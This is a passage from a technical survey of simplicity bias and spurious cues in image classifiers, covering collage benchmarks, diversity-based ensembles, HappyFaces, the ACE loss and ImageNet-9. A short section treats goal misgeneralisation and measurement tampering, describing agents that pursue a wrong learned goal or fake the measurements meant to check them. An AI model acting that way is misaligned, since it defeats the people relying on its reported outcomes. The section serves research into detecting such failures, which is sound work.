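The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the weights wⱼ, which start very close to zero. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once y·f(x) reaches 1. The theorem also requires at least on the order of d² examples, and d must be large compared with √k·log k.

Under these assumptions, a fixed number of gradient steps makes the test error very small, with high probability. At that point, each unit's weight on the linear feature has magnitude about 2/√k, while its weight on the slab feature is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d). The linear weight is therefore at least about √d times as large.

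The difference comes from the gradients. For the linear feature, every example that activates a hidden unit pushes that unit's first weight in the same direction. For the slab feature, positive examples with +1 and −1 push in opposite directions and nearly cancel as long as the slab weight is small, so that weight hardly grows. Meanwhile, the linear weight brings y·f(x) close to 1, where the loss vanishes and the weights stop changing.

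The proof depends heavily on this setting, in which a straight boundary classifies all the data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that condition for the early part of training. They show that if a two-layer network starts from small weights, its dominant hidden units cluster around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. Their result for the end of training covers only one family of datasets and relies on an assumption, supported by simulations, about a four-unit network. Neither proof covers the deep convolutional networks that produced the collage results.

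### Ten digits and ten kinds of photograph

With two classes, a network has to learn only one distinction. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested a ten-class version, in which digit 0 is always paired with the first CIFAR-10 class, digit 1 with the second, and so on. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, from unusually small starting weights to match their theory. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the features from its last layer, using randomly paired images labelled by their photographs.

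This classifier reached at most about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained in the same way on plain CIFAR-10. It reached about 99% when fitted to the digits' labels, so the bias towards the digit extends to ten classes. But 45% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the features contained some information about the photograph. This is consistent with the two-class networks relying only on the digit, because randomised accuracy measures only the information that affects a network's output, while a refitted classifier can also detect information in the features that doesn't affect it.

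With longer training, the refitted classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), or about 6 with ordinary starting weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the simple features keep growing until they dominate the others. In support of this, the drop disappeared when they put no limit on the size of the refitted classifier's weights, but those weights then became about 50 times larger.

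### When some digits contradict the photograph

When the digit is only partly correlated with the label, the strength of the correlation determines which half of the collage is the better predictor. If GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy is a fair guide to how well the photograph predicts the label, the digit is the better predictor at 99% correlation, the photograph is better at 90%, and the two are about equal at 95%.

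Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated their ten-class experiment with a 5% chance that the digit did not match the label. They still found a bias toward the digit, but it no longer declined late in training. That decline may therefore depend on the digit matching the label in every training example.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two training algorithms on the two-class collages at the same strength. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, estimated from a small batch of examples. *Adam* divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A weight with small but consistent gradients can then move about as far as one with large gradients, which should help the network learn features like the slab in the theorem above.

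The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of digit and vehicle. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete collages | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Complete collages, last layer refitted on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

With SGD, the network followed the digit on about 99% of images in its worst group, so a training set with 5% conflicting examples can still produce almost exclusive reliance on the digit. Adam reduced this reliance, but the result was still far from the 50% that random guessing would give. The second row is harder to interpret because a black rectangle is unlike anything in training. A network that gave the same answer for every such image would have a worst-group accuracy of zero even if it encoded some information about vehicles. The last row is evidence that both networks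 still encoded the vehicle.

Adam does not always have this advantage. Shah and colleagues had tried it on their synthetic data, using networks with four kinds of hidden unit, and every network used only the simplest feature. That feature was perfectly correlated with the label, so using the slabs would not have reduced the training error. They had also rotated the data at random, which spreads every feature over all the input numbers. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it may help a neglected feature less when that feature has no input of its own. Vasudeva and colleagues prove their result for data in which each feature has its own input.

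Another of their experiments suggests that a network does not always rely exclusively on a simple cue, even when the cue is completely correlated with the label. They put a patch of two by two pixels in the corner of MNIST images, coloured red for the digit 0 and green for 1 and 2, and swapped the colours at test. A network that used only the patch would get every test image wrong. A two-layer network scored 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam, so in most images the digit's shape outweighed the patch. The patch is simple but small, so how strongly a cue registers in the input probably matters as well as how simple it is.

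At 90%, one recent result looks quite different. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, used a smaller training set with the digit below the photograph:

| Group | Digit agrees with label? | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Car with 0 | Yes | 3,592 | 490 |
| Car with 1 | No | 398 | 490 |
| Truck with 0 | No | 398 | 490 |
| Truck with 1 | Yes | 3,592 | 490 |

After ordinary training (ERM), a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% and an average accuracy of 88.83%. It therefore classified at least 78.6% of the images with a conflicting digit according to the photograph, so it no longer relied only on the digit, although the digit still caused errors. The paper's proposed method adjusts only the last layer of the trained network, guided by the validation images with the highest loss, and raised the worst-group accuracy to 90.4%.

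The training set-ups also differed, so the gap between 0.81% and 78.6% cannot be attributed to the change from 95% to 90% correlation alone. The ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many cars and trucks, so it did not have to learn the harder feature from scratch. An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that earlier training on the harder feature can matter even under complete correlation. They first trained a network on slab features alone and then added a linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature but also kept using the slabs, whereas networks with random starting weights had relied on the linear feature alone.

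## Four-part collages: can training find every predictive feature?

Teney and colleagues extended the collages of digits and vehicles to four blocks and treated no single block as the correct one to learn from. Their benchmark measures whether a training method can find every feature that predicts the label, including those that models don't learn with ordinary training.

### Four blocks and four test sets

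Each collage is a square of four small greyscale images from four standard collections. The label determines the class in every block:

| Block | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 1 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Pullover | Coat |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Car | Truck |

All four blocks match the label in all 51,200 training collages. The four test sets have 10,240 collages each. In each set, one block still matches the label and the other three show either class at random. A network that uses only the house numbers should do well on the SVHN test set and score about 50% on the other three.

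The designers of the collages do not specify which block the label refers to, so no block is a bad cue that a good classifier should ignore, as the background is on Waterbirds. The four test sets contain the same kind of image and differ only in which block supplies the label. A single network cannot do well on all four, because the blocks indicate conflicting labels in most test images. The highest average accuracy it can expect across the four sets is about 69%, which it would reach by reading every block perfectly and answering with the majority. A higher average requires several networks that rely on different blocks, so the benchmark scores a collection of networks.

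Teney and his co-authors had tried Colored MNIST and found it too easy for this purpose, because it stores colour in separate input channels and the network doesn't have to separate colour from shape itself.

### What ordinary training finds

The experiments used a very small network, with two fully connected hidden layers of 16 units, and shrank each collage to 16 by 16 pixels. To find out how much this network could learn from each block, the researchers trained it on collages in which only that block predicted the label. These scores are the upper bounds below. The other rows come from the ordinary training set, with 32 networks per method and the best score among them on each test set:

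| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary (ERM) | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Penalty on output size | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |

The 32 ordinary networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them relied on the handwritten digit. Dropout, which here hides random pixels during training, helped by a few points. The two penalties, which are general methods for making networks smoother or less confident, did not help at all.

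The upper bounds make these results harder to interpret. All four blocks agree with the label equally often, but this network cannot classify them equally well. Each block is only 8 by 8 grey pixels after shrinking, which leaves very little detail for telling a car from a truck. The digit is therefore both the simpler and the better predictor for this network, so simplicity bias may not be the whole explanation.

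The follow-up paper *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) makes simplicity bias more plausible. It repeated the test with features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which raised the upper bounds to 98.0% for SVHN, 92.3% for Fashion-MNIST and 89.9% for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still scored about 50% on all three, even though the SVHN house number now predicted the label almost as well as the MNIST digit.

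### A penalty on aligned gradients

To find the neglected blocks, Teney and colleagues train many networks at once and penalise them for relying on the same pixels. With gᵢ for the i-th network and R(gᵢ) for its loss on the training set, the objective is to

minimise Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ · Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

Here xₖ is a training image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The *input gradient* ∇gᵢ(xₖ) gives, for each pixel, how much the network's highest class score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The dot product multiplies the two networks' gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results.

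If two networks rely on the same strokes of the digit, their gradients are large at the same pixels and the penalty is high. If one relies on the digit and the other on the photograph, at least one of the two gradients is close to zero at every pixel, so the penalty is also close to zero. The first term still rewards correct labels, so a network that moves away from the digit has to rely on another feature that predicts them.

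The gradients also affect what the networks do on unfamiliar images. For an image x near a training image xₖ, a network's score is approximately

gᵢ(x) ≈ gᵢ(xₖ) + (x − xₖ) · ∇gᵢ(xₖ)

Training on the labels makes the first part similar across the networks. The penalty makes the second part differ, so the networks' predictions diverge as x moves away from the training data. If ordinary training always finds the simplest rule, a network that has to learn a different rule will probably learn a more complex one.

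The penalty produced networks that used each of the four blocks. The table again gives the best score on each test set, averaged over five runs:

| Networks trained together | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| 32 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
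| 96 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

With 96 networks, the best scores cover 87% of the distance from chance to the upper bound on SVHN, 79% on Fashion-MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST score falls by about 4 points. The dip on SVHN with 16 networks is probably noise, since that score had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

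The method needs dozens of networks to find four features, possibly because networks can differ from one another without using different blocks. In an early version, which trained the networks one after another, each new network relied on a different pixel of the digit and never used the other blocks. Training the networks in parallel worked better, but the follow-up found a similar weakness. Under the gradient penalty alone, networks often relied on one or a few isolated pixels, which satisfies the penalty without finding a new block.

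The follow-up also reported much lower accuracy for small collections of networks. Eight networks with the original penalty averaged 64.2%, compared with 73.7% in the first paper, and it took 128 to reach 79.2%. The follow-up used smoother images and a smaller network, which may account for the difference, but the early result for eight networks is evidently fragile. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad then added a second penalty, which discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in real images. With this penalty and some fine-tuning, eight networks averaged 84.8%, against an upper bound of 85.5% in their set-up. However, the method learned which changes are realistic from unlabelled images that included the test sets, so it used information that the original method does not.

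### Does oracle selection make the scores meaningless?

All the scores for collections depend on oracle selection. The researchers tested every network on each test set and reported the best score, which usually came from a different network each time. Luck adds little to these scores, because the best of 96 networks that guessed at random would score about 51% on 10,240 test images. But someone who had trained 96 networks for a real task would not know which one to use.

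Teney and colleagues answer that no training method could determine which block to rely on either, because the training labels don't favour one over another. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, and they prefer to add it after training, by choosing among the trained networks. A user might test the networks on a small labelled sample from the new conditions, or ask an expert to look at which parts of the image each one uses. The best network's score shows what an ideal selection rule could achieve, even if nobody has invented that rule yet. They also argue that other methods benefit from a hidden form of oracle selection, because researchers seldom publish a method that fails on the test set.

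This is a good defence of the collages as a test of what training can find, but a weaker defence of the method as a way to build a robust classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it has no strategy for choosing its settings. They accept that an incomplete method can be a useful step in research, as long as its authors label oracle results clearly and limit their access to the test data. Teney and his co-authors label their results, but in their experiment on photographs of activities, they used the test set to choose both λ and the best network.

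*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the gap between oracle and ordinary selection to measure how much test information may have leaked. It finds that the gap shrinks when researchers use several test domains, because it is harder to tune a model to all of them at once. The collages have four test sets, but the best model is chosen separately for each, so they lack this protection.

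A small labelled sample from the test distribution may be enough to replace the oracle. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used for tumour detection. They set aside 1% of the images from the test hospital, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the test set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also justifies oracle selection on the grounds that a few labelled test samples may be available in practice.

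On the collages, a rough calculation suggests that a few dozen labelled test images would be enough to identify the best network for house numbers among 96 candidates. Identifying the best network for photographs would take a few hundred, because that network is right only 61.7% of the time. As on Colored MNIST, however, a user could train on those images instead, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary network whose last layer has been refitted on them. The collage results do not include that comparison.

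Even a perfect oracle can only choose from the networks that were trained. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that diversity alone does not guarantee that any of them is good. For N test images, there is always a set of 2N − 1 classifiers in which every pair disagrees on at least half of the images and none is more accurate than guessing. Diversity can still be useful in practice because training does not pick rules at random from all possible ones, so the result depends on which rules the architecture and its earlier training make easy to learn.

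There is also some evidence that the oracle's advantage extends beyond the images used for selection. Teney and his co-authors trained 64 networks on cartoons, photographs and sketches from PACS, a collection of images in several visual styles, and picked the one that did best on paintings. They then used that network to detect horses and people in a different collection, VLCS. It scored 79.7% on an area-under-curve measure, compared with 74.6% for the best of 64 ordinary networks, picked the same way.

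### Small networks and blocks that never move

The collages suit this penalty because each block always appears in its own corner and a fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel. Two networks that use different pixels will therefore often use different features. In ordinary photographs, a bird can appear anywhere, so the same pixel shows the bird in one image and the background in another. A digit's shape and colour would also be hard to separate with this penalty if both occupied the same pixels. The dataset has a version with the blocks in random order, but the reported experiments use the fixed order.

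Besides diversity, changing the *activation function*, the simple formula that each hidden unit applies to its input, can also get a small network to use a harder block. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests this on collages of one digit and one photograph, this time with ten classes. The network again relied only on the digit when it used the usual formula, but switched to the photograph when the formula was learned for that purpose. It was still less accurate than a network trained on photographs whose labels were unambiguous. Simplicity bias is therefore not an inevitable result of gradient descent. But the researchers learned each formula from validation images in which only the desired block predicted the label, so this method also requires them to specify which feature to use.

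### BAR: photographs of activities

Teney and colleagues also tested the penalty on Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a set of real photographs introduced by *Learning from Failure* (2020). The task is to recognise six activities, each of which has a typical place in the training set:

| Activity | Place in the training images |
|---|---|
| Climbing | Rock wall |
| Diving | Underwater |
| Fishing | Water surface |
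| Racing | Paved track |
| Throwing | Playing field |
| Vaulting | Sky |

Crowdworkers sorted the photographs by answering questions about the activity and the place. Photographs of an activity in its typical place went into the training set (1,941 images), and the others went into the test set (654 images), which includes people climbing ice instead of rock. As *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) points out, the training set has no conflicting examples, so the same labels would also fit the task of recognising places.

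The classifiers were small networks on top of features from a ResNet-50 that stayed fixed. The penalty therefore compared gradients across the ResNet's features instead of across pixels. Each row below is a collection of 64 classifiers:

| Training | Average classifier | All 64 combined | Best classifier (oracle) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
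| Penalty on output size | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Diversity penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The best classifier improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, or about 14 more correct photographs out of 654. Two older penalties that don't make the classifiers differ came within 0.1 points of that. The combined score is better evidence for diversity because it needs no oracle to pick a classifier. It rose by 3 points and ended 0.9 points above the best older penalty, although λ was still chosen partly using the test set.

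These gains are small compared with the difference a better baseline makes. *Learning from Failure* reported 51.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for its own method, which gives more weight to images that are hard for a deliberately biased network. The ordinary classifiers of Teney and his co-authors averaged 62.0%, so a better-tuned baseline with a different ResNet closed nearly all of that gap without any attempt to remove the bias.

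The BAR results show that the penalty can help on natural images, but they don't show why. BAR has no matched control with the same people in their typical places, so the gain could come from relying less on the background or from recognizing the activities better in general. The gain is also much smaller than those on the collages, where the penalty added more than 30 points on house numbers.

Later work still uses BAR, but not always the same version. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tests on it with a ResNet-18 and takes the scores of competing methods from their original papers. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) uses training sets in which 1% or 5% of the images are conflicting examples. At 1%, ordinary training scores 68.0%, higher than the best oracle-selected classifier in the table above. The method from *Learning from Failure* scores 68.3%, only 0.3 points more than ordinary training,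 compared with an 11-point advantage in its original paper.

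## Faces with words: benchmarks where the training labels fit two concepts

HappyFaces, like the four-part collages, treats every predictive feature as a possible answer. It requires only two classifiers, though, and supplies unlabelled images to help find them. The company Aligned AI released it in 2022. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes three sets of images:

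- In the labelled set, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face carries the word SAD.
- The unlabelled set mixes all four combinations of face and word.
- The validation set has equal numbers of all four combinations. A test set that Aligned AI kept back has a similar make-up.

A method has to use the first two sets to produce one classifier that classifies by the word and another that classifies by the expression. The labels fit both equally well. The unlabelled images show that the word and expression don't always match, but not which of them the label is supposed to follow. A person can settle that afterwards by labelling a single unsmiling face with the word HAPPY on it.

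EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) was a public competition that posed the same kind of puzzle, using images of old and young faces with the word "old" or "young" written on them.

### The mix rate and the two scores

The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images that are conflicting examples. A low mix rate makes the task harder, because the method has few images from which to learn that there are two concepts. HappyFaces has two scores:

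- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right,
- the average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%, where 1 is perfect.

When it released the benchmark, Aligned AI compared DivDis, a published method, with two versions of its own unpublished one. The best results were an accuracy of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903.

According to Aligned AI, mostly random behaviour can reach 75%, which makes these figures less impressive. This is probably because the word and expression agree in half of the test images, which any classifier that has learned the labelled set gets right. If it guesses on the other half, it scores 75%. Two identical copies of an ordinary classifier also average 75%. If both read only the word, one scores 100% as the word classifier and the other scores 50% as the expression classifier.

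The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 75% to 100%. Assuming no errors on the agreeing images, an accuracy of 92.5% means the classifiers were right on 85% of the conflicting ones. The average over mix rates is harder to raise because at a mix rate of 0% the unlabelled set has no conflicting images, and even a good method should score about 75%.

### Why a face classifier stands in for an agent

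*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system trained on one goal pursues another that fitted the training data equally well. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels with the coin at the far right learned to run right, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Aligned AI gives the example of a system that prescribes medicine or rescues people, has only dealt with adults, and now encounters a baby. Ideally, the system would detect that its training does not determine what it should do, identify the goals consistent with that training, and ask a human to choose between them.

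HappyFaces is a much simpler version of this. A classifier replaces the agent, and it retrains once on all the unlabelled images instead of learning continually. It then needs one answer from a human. Aligned AI points out that this answer gives more information than the label of one image, because it identifies the rule the labels were meant to follow.

The company considers the wrong rule a safety risk because a powerful system might act on it. If a system meant to make people happy had learned to read the word instead of the expression, it could satisfy that rule by writing HAPPY on everyone. But reading the expression would also be a mistake if the task were to extract text, so always preferring the more complex feature would not solve the problem.

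The analogy captures one part of goal misgeneralisation, the ambiguity of the training signal, but little of the rest. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, an agent's actions affect what it encounters next. HappyFaces also supplies a batch of images known to contain conflicts, whereas a deployed system would have to recognise the first conflict itself.

### Independence and maximal disagreement

The main methods for this task train two classifiers on the same labels and reward them for disagreeing on the unlabelled images. The methods differ in how much disagreement they reward.

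*DivDis*, from Lee and colleagues, uses one network with two *heads*, which are final layers that each give their own answer from shared features. It aims for statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's. With ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the two answers on an unlabelled image, the extra loss is their mutual information:

L_MI = D_KL( P(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ P(ŷ₁)·P(ŷ₂) )

D_KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero when the heads' answers are independent. An optional term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head gives the same answer for every unlabelled image.

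Lee and colleagues chose independence over complete disagreement because two heads that always give opposite answers on the unlabelled images can still rely on the same feature.

*D-BAT* takes the other course. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train an ordinary network and then a second one that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first on the unlabelled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to class 1, the extra loss for each image is

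−log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks disagree if each draws its answer independently. The loss is zero only when this probability is 1. The second network should differ from the first as much as possible while still fitting the training labels, because ordinary training may have found the wrong rule.

Both methods did well on some completely correlated datasets. On Waterbirds-CC, a version of Waterbirds without the conflicting training images, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two and 33.4% for two networks with the gradient penalty from the collage experiments. On collages of digits and clothing, D-BAT raised accuracy from 52.9% to 94.8%.

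The results for digits joined to CIFAR photographs are less clear. With random digits, DivDis scored over 75% and D-BAT scored 73.3%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. But a network would also score 75% if it got the agreeing images right and guessed on the others, or if it used only the photographs and misclassified a quarter of them. As separate evidence, Lee and colleagues show a heat map for one training image, which highlights the digit for one head and the photograph for the other.

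DivDis also needs very few labels to choose between its heads. It requests labels for the images on which the heads differ most, and on the digit–photograph collages one label was enough. On Waterbirds-CC and on CelebA-CC, a similar dataset of faces, DivDis with 4 target labels beat two alternatives that used 128, one of which refitted the last layer of an ordinary network. This result favours diversity, and the experiments on four-part collages had no such comparison. But the alternatives did not have the unlabelled target images, so part of the advantage may come from those.

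### ACE: confident disagreement on a share of the images

Neither loss works well at every mix rate. Benoit and colleagues varied the rate on the digit–photograph collages and found that DivDis worked best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, where every unlabelled image is a conflicting example. At other rates, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points. Adjusting the weight of the loss or the number of classifiers did not make up for this drop.

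Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, propose a loss that requires only a minimum amount of disagreement. Aligned AI partly funded the work. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and training then repeats these steps on batches of unlabelled images:

1. For each image, compute how probable it is that the first head answers 0 and the second 1, and how probable the reverse is.
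2. Select the images with the highest probability of each pattern, as many as the lower bound requires.
3. Train the heads on the selected images as if those patterns were their true labels.
4. Leave the other images out of the disagreement loss, so the heads are free to agree on them.

For two heads and N unlabelled images, a simplified form of the loss is

L_ACE = (1/N) Σₓ { m₀₁(x)·[−log(1 − p₁(x)) − log p₂(x)] + m₁₀(x)·[−log p₁(x) − log(1 − p₂(x))] }

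Here p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the heads' probabilities for class 1. The mask m₀₁(x) is 1 if x is among the k₀₁ images most likely to have the pattern (0, 1), and 0 otherwise. The number k₀₁ is N times the lower bound for that pattern, rounded down. The mask m₁₀ works the same way for the pattern (1, 0).

Suppose 30 out of 100 unlabelled images are conflicting examples, 15 of each kind. The correct pair of classifiers disagrees on those 30 and agrees on the other 70. D-BAT penalises all 70 agreements. With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects 10 images, and the correct pair has zero loss. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 50, so at least 20 of them get a label that is wrong for one of the classifiers.

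| Loss | Disagreements that minimise it, per 100 images | Mix rates at which it suits the correct pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| DivDis (evenly split concepts) | 50 | 0.5 |
| D-BAT | 100 | 1.0 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 10 or more | 0.1 and above |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 50 or more | 0.5 and above |

Daniels and colleagues prove the results in the last column for two concepts, provided ACE's bound holds for each pattern it applies to. The guarantee is only that no other pair of classifiers has a lower loss than the correct one, so wrong pairs may have the same loss. The paper acknowledges that ordinary training without a disagreement term has the same guarantee. A very low bound is therefore safe but does little to help the heads learn the right concepts.

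### Six datasets and a range of mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation in the labelled set:

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Toy grid | Position on one axis | Position on the other axis |
| FashionMNIST–MNIST | Top or bottom (clothing) | Digit |
| CIFAR–MNIST | Car or truck | Digit |
| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background |
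| CelebA-CC | Hair colour | Gender |
| MultiNLI-CC-Binary (text) | Whether two sentences contradict each other | Negation words |

They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0, ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The main measure was accuracy on both concepts, as on HappyFaces. They chose each method's settings without target labels.

Averaged over the datasets, ACE did best when its bound was below the true mix rate but fairly close to it. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy as the mix rate moved away from the values that suit their losses. The paper only plots the accuracies for each dataset, but some differences are clear. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the text dataset, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had about the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate, including those below the bound. One reason is probably that the bound starts at zero and rises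 during training, which helped this version considerably at low mix rates. DivDis learned the core feature better than the cue on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, although ordinary training favors the cue on both.

Uneven classes also change the mix rate at which DivDis should work best. On CelebA-CC, nearly all conflicting examples are of one kind. Independent answers would disagree on 40% of the images when the true mix rate is 0.1, four times too many, but on the correct 75% when it is 0.75. On the text dataset, at a mix rate of 0.1, independent answers would disagree on 21% of examples, about twice the correct share.

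ACE has a similar weakness. It worked better with a separate bound for each pattern on the three evenly balanced datasets, and better with one bound for both patterns on the other three. The choice had a large effect, so a user needs to know roughly how the conflicts are distributed as well as how many there are.

On the standard Waterbirds, where the correlation is partial, the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% for ACE with a bound of 0.5, 67.7% for DivDis, 53.9% for ACE with a bound of 0.1, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. The figure for ordinary training is somewhat low, since Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% on the same dataset. ACE has a stronger result on the background, which its second head identified 90.7% of the time without any background labels, compared with 72.9% for DivDis.

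Researchers disagree about how to choose settings without target labels. Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy on labelled data from the training distribution is a good enough guide for DivDis, citing results on the standard Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues reply that when the cue and the label are completely correlated, a classifier that uses only the cue is already perfect on such data. In their experiments, DivDis's loss on that data did not correlate with its test results. For ACE, they added the disagreement loss on unlabelled validation images to the loss on labelled data, and the sum tracked test accuracy almost perfectly.

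The same total can help set the lower bound, because it should rise once the bound exceeds the true mix rate. The signal was very strong on the synthetic datasets and moderate on photographs. But Daniels and colleagues chose their cut-off, which they describe as ad hoc, using the true mix rates and test results.

They also tried ACE on a task closer to goal misgeneralisation. In *measurement tampering detection*, a language model must distinguish good outcomes from cases where an agent has faked the measurements. The two concepts, good outcomes and good measurements, agree on the trusted examples, but about 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted set are fakes. ACE beat DivDis and two simple baselines on both datasets, and on one it came within one percentage point of the best specialised method. Unlike ACE, that method relies on disagreements between several measurements.

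### Clusters, target images and the number of concepts

A commenter on Aligned AI's announcement argued that HappyFaces is a clustering problem. One could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled set to identify the two in which word and expression agree. One classifier would then label one of the remaining clusters happy and the other sad, and the second classifier would do the reverse. The commenter said this simple version would probably not win, because the clustering step ignores the labels, and suggested that a method using both clustering and labels would do better.

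The objection seems largely right for the simpler datasets. Daniels and colleagues even replaced the evenly spread points in their toy grid with four tight, well-separated groups. It is less clear that photographs of faces would cluster by expression, since they also differ in age, pose and lighting. A method that succeeded on faces would have to use the labels to find the relevant differences.

Participants in the same discussion considered cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the word and the other only the face. Cropping would defeat the purpose, because it relies on a person knowing the two concepts. The commenter replied that a buyer of a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed and described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that engineers would add to a system they already understand, to catch unexpected splits between concepts after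 deployment.

All three methods also need images from the new conditions before they can train. Lee and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, and deployed systems do collect unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues tested how closely the images must match. When they replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with other CIFAR classes, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT's accuracy on the digit–photograph collages fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. On the digit–clothing collages, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the second network may learn to tell unlabelled images from training images and change its answers accordingly, without using a new feature. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) develops a version of D-BAT that needs no separate unlabelled set. Aligned AI eventually aims to detect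 the ambiguity from a single image.

Anyone using HappyFaces also knows in advance that there are two concepts to find, while the labels on ordinary photographs may fit many more. DivDis can have any number of heads, and in a toy problem with two input numbers, 20 heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. On images, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from more than two classifiers. D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC stayed at 57.1% with two to five networks of one type, and DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew large. Daniels and colleagues defined ACE for any number of concepts but tested it only with two heads. They acknowledge that even two heads that both fit the labels may disagree about something irrelevant.

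## ImageNet-9: separating objects from their backgrounds

The spurious cue in ImageNet-9 is the background, which photographers introduced unintentionally, whereas designers added the cue deliberately in most of the benchmarks above. Xiao and colleagues cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to measure how much classifiers trained on ordinary photographs depend on the background. Because nobody had set the strength of the correlation, they also had to measure how well the background predicts the label.

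### Taking the photographs apart

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are narrow (116 of them are kinds of dog). To cut out an object, Xiao and his co-authors needed a *bounding box*, a rectangle an annotator has drawn around it. Too few photographs had one to build a dataset with the original classes, so they merged 370 of those classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each of the nine has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

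They separated objects from backgrounds as follows:

1. They kept photographs with exactly one box. For the background-only images, they also left out photographs in which the box covered more than 90% of the picture.
2. GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels belong to an object, produced the cut-out.
3. To get a background without its object, they took the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the box, repeated it until it filled the picture, and covered the box with the result.
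4. In the test set only, they went through the images by hand. They removed very bad cut-outs, cut-outs that still carried much of their old background, and backgrounds that still contained an object of the class.

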